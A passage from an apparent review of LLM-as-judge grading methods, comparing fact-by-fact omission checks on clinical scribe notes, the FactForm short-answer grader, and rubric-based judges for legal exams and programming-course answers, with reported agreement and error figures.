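A fact-by-fact grader differs from an ordinary judge in having a list and in giving a separate verdict on each item. To measure the two contributions, Fox and colleagues added the pipeline's list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score. They compared paired discrimination on omissions, where 0.5 is chance:

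| Judge | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no list | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with the list | 0.634 |
| A present-or-absent verdict for each fact | 0.786 |

They conclude that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. Even with the list, the judge used only four different scores for 198 notes, so the scores left out most of what it might have found in individual facts.

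The "third" is rough because the middle row comes from a single run. The judge without the list ranged from 0.508 to 0.603 over three runs, so the list's share ranges from about 17% to 45%, depending on which of those runs one compares.

More reasoning also helped, but less than separate verdicts did. It raised the judge to 0.670 without a list and to 0.699 with one.

An ordinary prompt with the same reasoning allowance scored 0.670 without any instruction to list facts, and the single call scored 0.669 on the same pairs. This makes it harder to attribute the single call's score to listing facts. The single call's advantage is that it gives clean notes a perfect score, which makes a simple cutoff possible. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would also do this, so the evidence that checking facts one by one helps is stronger for the pipeline.

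Another objection is that the pipeline resembles the way the researchers built their benchmark, since both start by having the same model list facts from the transcript. A simpler fact-by-fact recipe, with different prompts and another model writing the list, reached 0.801, so the result doesn't depend on that one model. But this recipe also starts from the transcript's facts, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

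### Restated facts and real notes

Neither detector works on the 57 notes that still state the deleted fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single call flagged 4, which is about its false-alarm rate. Without these notes, the detection rate would be 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the single call.

The pipeline's failure to flag these notes is an error only if the fact has to appear in a particular place. Fox and colleagues argue that it often does, because in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark, the remaining statement was under a different heading from the deleted one. A clinician who reads only the examination findings could miss something mentioned only in the plan. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, which in effect makes location a requirement.

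Real notes were also harder for the detectors. The researchers ran both on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, including 87 with an omission that a panel of models had verified. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the notes that the panel had cleared. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. The cleared notes may contain omissions that the panel missed, so these false-alarm rates are probably too high.

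After the researchers reset the single call's cutoff on the real notes, it caught 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms. They did not find a comparable setting for the pipeline. The pipeline's flags were still useful, since it named the same fact as the panel in 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

The pipeline also needs a second judge to catch false statements. On notes with added or altered content, the pipeline's coverage score was only 0.661, below all eight ordinary designs, because an invented symptom doesn't remove anything from the list. The single call scored 0.978 on the same notes.

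### FactForm: fixed questions for short answers

FactForm, a grader by Feng and colleagues, applies closed questions to short factual answers. It uses the five-field form described earlier instead of a list of required facts. The judge receives a short factual note along with the references.

To produce the note, a model reads only the question and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia. A program collects about 4,000 characters of relevant passages, and a second model call summarizes them in at most six sentences or reports that they don't settle the question. None of these steps uses the answer, so the answer can't influence which evidence the model finds, and the same note can be reused for every answer to the question.

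A program uses the completed form to assign a base value. The table also shows how often answers in the trial received each value and how many of those answers human annotators considered correct.

| Result of the form | Base value | Share of answers | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference | 1 | 55.3% | 98% |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 | 6.8% | 81% |
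| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 | 19.7% | 9% |
| Coarser than the references, note silent | 0.85 | 0.4% | 88% |
| Partial, note silent | 0.6 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Different, note silent, judge thinks it correct | 0.75 | 2.2% | 95% |
| Different, note silent, judge unsure | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different, note silent, judge thinks it incorrect | 0 | 11.1% | 10% |
| Several candidates | 0.25 | 2.1% | 69% |
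| No answer | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |

If the answer contains a material error, meaning a false statement about the thing asked, the program multiplies the base value by 0.25. The result is B. The judge also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is

s = 0.9B + 0.1h

Suppose the answer is "Charlotte and Emily", the note doesn't cover it, and the judge sets h at 0.3. A partial answer with no material error has a base value B of 0.6, so the score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. If the judge also found a material error, B would be 0.15 and the score would be 0.165 with the same h.

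The result is less predictable when the note names all three sisters. With h still at 0.3, a judge could choose "supports" because both names are right, which gives a score of 0.93, or "contradicts" because it reads the answer as a complete list, which gives 0.03. The judge could also decide that the note doesn't settle the matter, which brings the score back to 0.57. The form therefore leaves part of the decision about completeness to the judge.

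### Accepting reference matches first

If an answer matches a reference, FactForm accepts it without consulting the note. Feng and colleagues chose this order because a judge that saw only the references had wrongly accepted just 5 of the 624 answers used in development and wrongly rejected 66. Most of the wrong rejections happened because the references were incomplete, so extra evidence is most useful for answers that don't match.

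For example, the references for "What is the largest city in Ohio?" still gave Cleveland. The answer "Columbus" didn't match, but the Wikipedia note supported it, and FactForm scored it 1.00.

The shortcut is risky if the reference is incomplete. In the earlier question about a river's source and end, the reference gave only the end. An answer that also gave only the end would match it and get a base value of 1. The check for material errors wouldn't catch this because the answer contains nothing false.

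### What the FactForm trial measured

Feng and colleagues fixed the grader and their criteria for success before testing it on the 998 answers described earlier. People had relabeled 400 of those answers by checking the facts. Feng and colleagues compared eight existing graders by balanced error, the average of lenient and strict error. The table shows four of them. AUC measures how well a grader's scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

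| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |
| Judge that returns 0 or 1 | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| Five-point judge | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 |

FactForm had the lowest balanced error because it rejected far fewer correct answers, but its lenient error was nearly three times that of the judge that returns 0 or 1. It is therefore a good remedy for faulty references, but the trial gives no evidence that it makes a judge less lenient toward incomplete answers.

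The values for coarser answers (0.85) and partial answers (0.6) also had little effect. Only about 1% of answers received either value, and the balanced error stayed at 0.077 when the first was changed to 0.75 or 1, or the second to 0.5 or 0.75.

The human labels mainly reflect factual correctness, so they would not have been a strict test of completeness anyway. The annotators' guide told them to mark an answer incorrect if it lacked a required part, but they had to decide from the question alone which parts were required. The annotators accepted two-thirds of the few answers that FactForm graded as partial with a silent note.

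Both the note and the form reduced balanced error. Without the note, it rose to 0.087. When the judge got the same information and rules but returned only a probability, the error rose to 0.092. Giving the Wikipedia note to the three ordinary judges lowered their balanced errors to between 0.095 and 0.097, still above FactForm's. Dropping h barely changed the balanced error but lowered the AUC to 0.949, because many answers then had identical scores.

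FactForm's advantage came from answers that the original dataset had marked incorrect, where its balanced error was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the ordinary judges. The judge that returns 0 or 1 did better than FactForm on answers that the dataset had marked correct (0.192 against 0.244) and on the pilot answers (0.046 against 0.069). Feng and colleagues conclude that plain reference matching is hard to beat when the references are complete and up to date. It is also cheaper, at about $0.0008 per answer compared with $0.0034 for FactForm.

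Results with a different judge model were weaker. FactForm's scores differed by an average of 0.033 between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 0.021 for the five-point judge. Nearly all of FactForm's difference came from 4.4% of the answers, on which the two models filled in the form differently and reached very different scores. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm no longer had the lowest balanced error. On the 285 labeled answers that every grader scored, its balanced error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the ordinary judges, though the difference could be due to chance.

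### Rubrics for legal exams

Long answers need longer checklists, which law teachers have used for years as grading sheets. Nagl (2026) reviews studies of model judges that use such rubrics in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*. The review concludes that a rubric written for the specific task does more than anything else to bring a model's grades closer to human ones.

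In one of the studies, GPT-5 graded German student exams. With a sample solution and a grading scheme, its agreement with the human graders, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.60 in criminal law and 0.91 in public law. With neither, agreement was 0.31 and 0.58. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution. However, the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so they don't help every model.

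A study of four American law-school finals also found that the professor's rubric helped, but scoring each element separately added nothing. This seems to conflict with the clinical result, where separate verdicts mattered more than the list. A likely reason is that an exam grade sums up many points, so a judge can overlook one and still come close to the right total, whereas a judge checking for an omission has to get that one point right.

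As with the clinical coverage score, adding up small items can hide the one that matters most. In a Polish study, a model judge that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends that examiners define in advance which errors should lower the grade regardless of the total, though nobody tested whether such a rule would have caught these three.

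Rubrics can also rank answers poorly. Attorneys graded legal answers written at three levels of quality, and their pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. The researchers had created the levels by prompting a model, so real answers may differ in ways that a rubric captures better.

### A scale for missing teaching points

A judge can also check points one by one and still return a single grade. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) had a judge compare LLMs' answers to students' questions with an expert's answers. The judge listed the expert's main points, the missing points and any unnecessary additions, then gave a score from 0 to 5.

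In one example, a student converts angles to radians but never stores the results. The generated answer explains the problem and adds a remark about rounding. The judge lists no missing points and one extra point, and gives the answer a 4, the same score the expert gave.

The scale mixes omissions with other faults. A 3 can mean that one core idea is missing or that the answer contains a few extra details. Under the prompt, any score of 3 or higher also means that the answer covers the core teaching points, which contradicts the first meaning. The judge's list of missing points is more informative than the score, and a program could apply a stricter rule to that list without regrading the answers.

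On 100 answers, the judge matched the expert's score exactly 55% of the time and came within one point 91.66% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.655. Van Mullem and colleagues used the same 100 answers to adjust the prompt, so agreement on new answers may be lower. Half of the answers came from a run that asked for short responses, which tended to omit information, but there is no separate agreement figure for them.

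A one-point difference can also decide whether an answer counts as acceptable, because the scale's cutoff falls between 2 and 3. The judge doesn't receive the student's question, so it can't determine whether a point in the expert's answer was necessary. The prompt's only guidance on this is that the expert's extra tips are not essential.

### Two levels or three?

Many rubrics allow a middle verdict, such as "partly present", for each item. Nagl reports that judges agree better with people on yes-or-no verdicts than on partial credit or finer scales. But he warns that agreement rises partly because fewer labels contain less information.

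Suppose two graders check 100 items. They agree on 90, labeling 60 "present", 10 "partly present" and 20 "absent". On the other 10, one grader chooses "partly present" and the other "absent". If the benchmark's makers merge "partly present" with "absent", agreement rises from 90% to 100%, although the graders are no better at reading the answers. Answers also get no credit for partly present items under the merged labels.

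In the clinical study, the two-stage version of the pipeline, which marks facts only as present or absent, had a paired discrimination of 0.786 on omissions. The three-stage version, which allows a middle verdict, scored 0.762. The versions also differ in other ways, so the middle verdict may not explain the lower score. Fox and colleagues had designed the second stage around the middle verdict, but its apparent value for diagnosis did not hold up on new data, and the importance grades were more useful.

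Splitting an item into single facts avoids the problem for many incomplete answers. "November 1989" only partly matches "9 November 1989", but it clearly gives the month and year and not the day.

### Who writes the list?

For short factual questions, listing the required items takes little work because the reference answer already contains them. Long answers take more. Nagl cites PLawBench, a set of practical legal tasks in Chinese, where each task and its rubric took about three hours of expert time. At that rate, 500 tasks would take about 1,500 hours.

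Models can draft lists much faster, but they tend to include too much. Fox and colleagues tested a simple method that extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and required the note to cover them all, and it flagged 98.7% of clean notes. Nagl likewise finds that model-written rubrics are worse than expert ones, and he recommends that an expert review every draft.

Deciding which facts an answer must include is the hard part. When two models graded the importance of clinical details without guidance, they agreed little more than by chance (kappa 0.18). Two other models, given written criteria, reached a kappa of 0.66 on a larger set of details. The criteria probably explain much of the improvement, but whoever writes them also decides which omissions count against an answer.

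Under German examination law, examiners set their own standards for a task but must apply them equally to every student's answers. If an examiner finds a mistake in the rubric halfway through grading, Nagl proposes correcting it, recording the change and regrading the earlier answers on the affected criteria. Benchmark developers who add a required fact after grading some models need to do the same, or the models' scores won't be comparable.

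A fixed list can also penalize a good answer for taking a different route. Nagl describes an exam in which the answer to question A decides whether question B arises. If a student gives a defensible "no" to A, there may be nothing to say about B, but a judge with a simple checklist would mark every point under B as missing. He therefore wants judges to distinguish "not met" from "not applicable". Someone still has to set the maximum score. If A is worth four points and B six, scoring the student out of ten penalizes a valid answer, while scoring out of four gives full marks for much less work.
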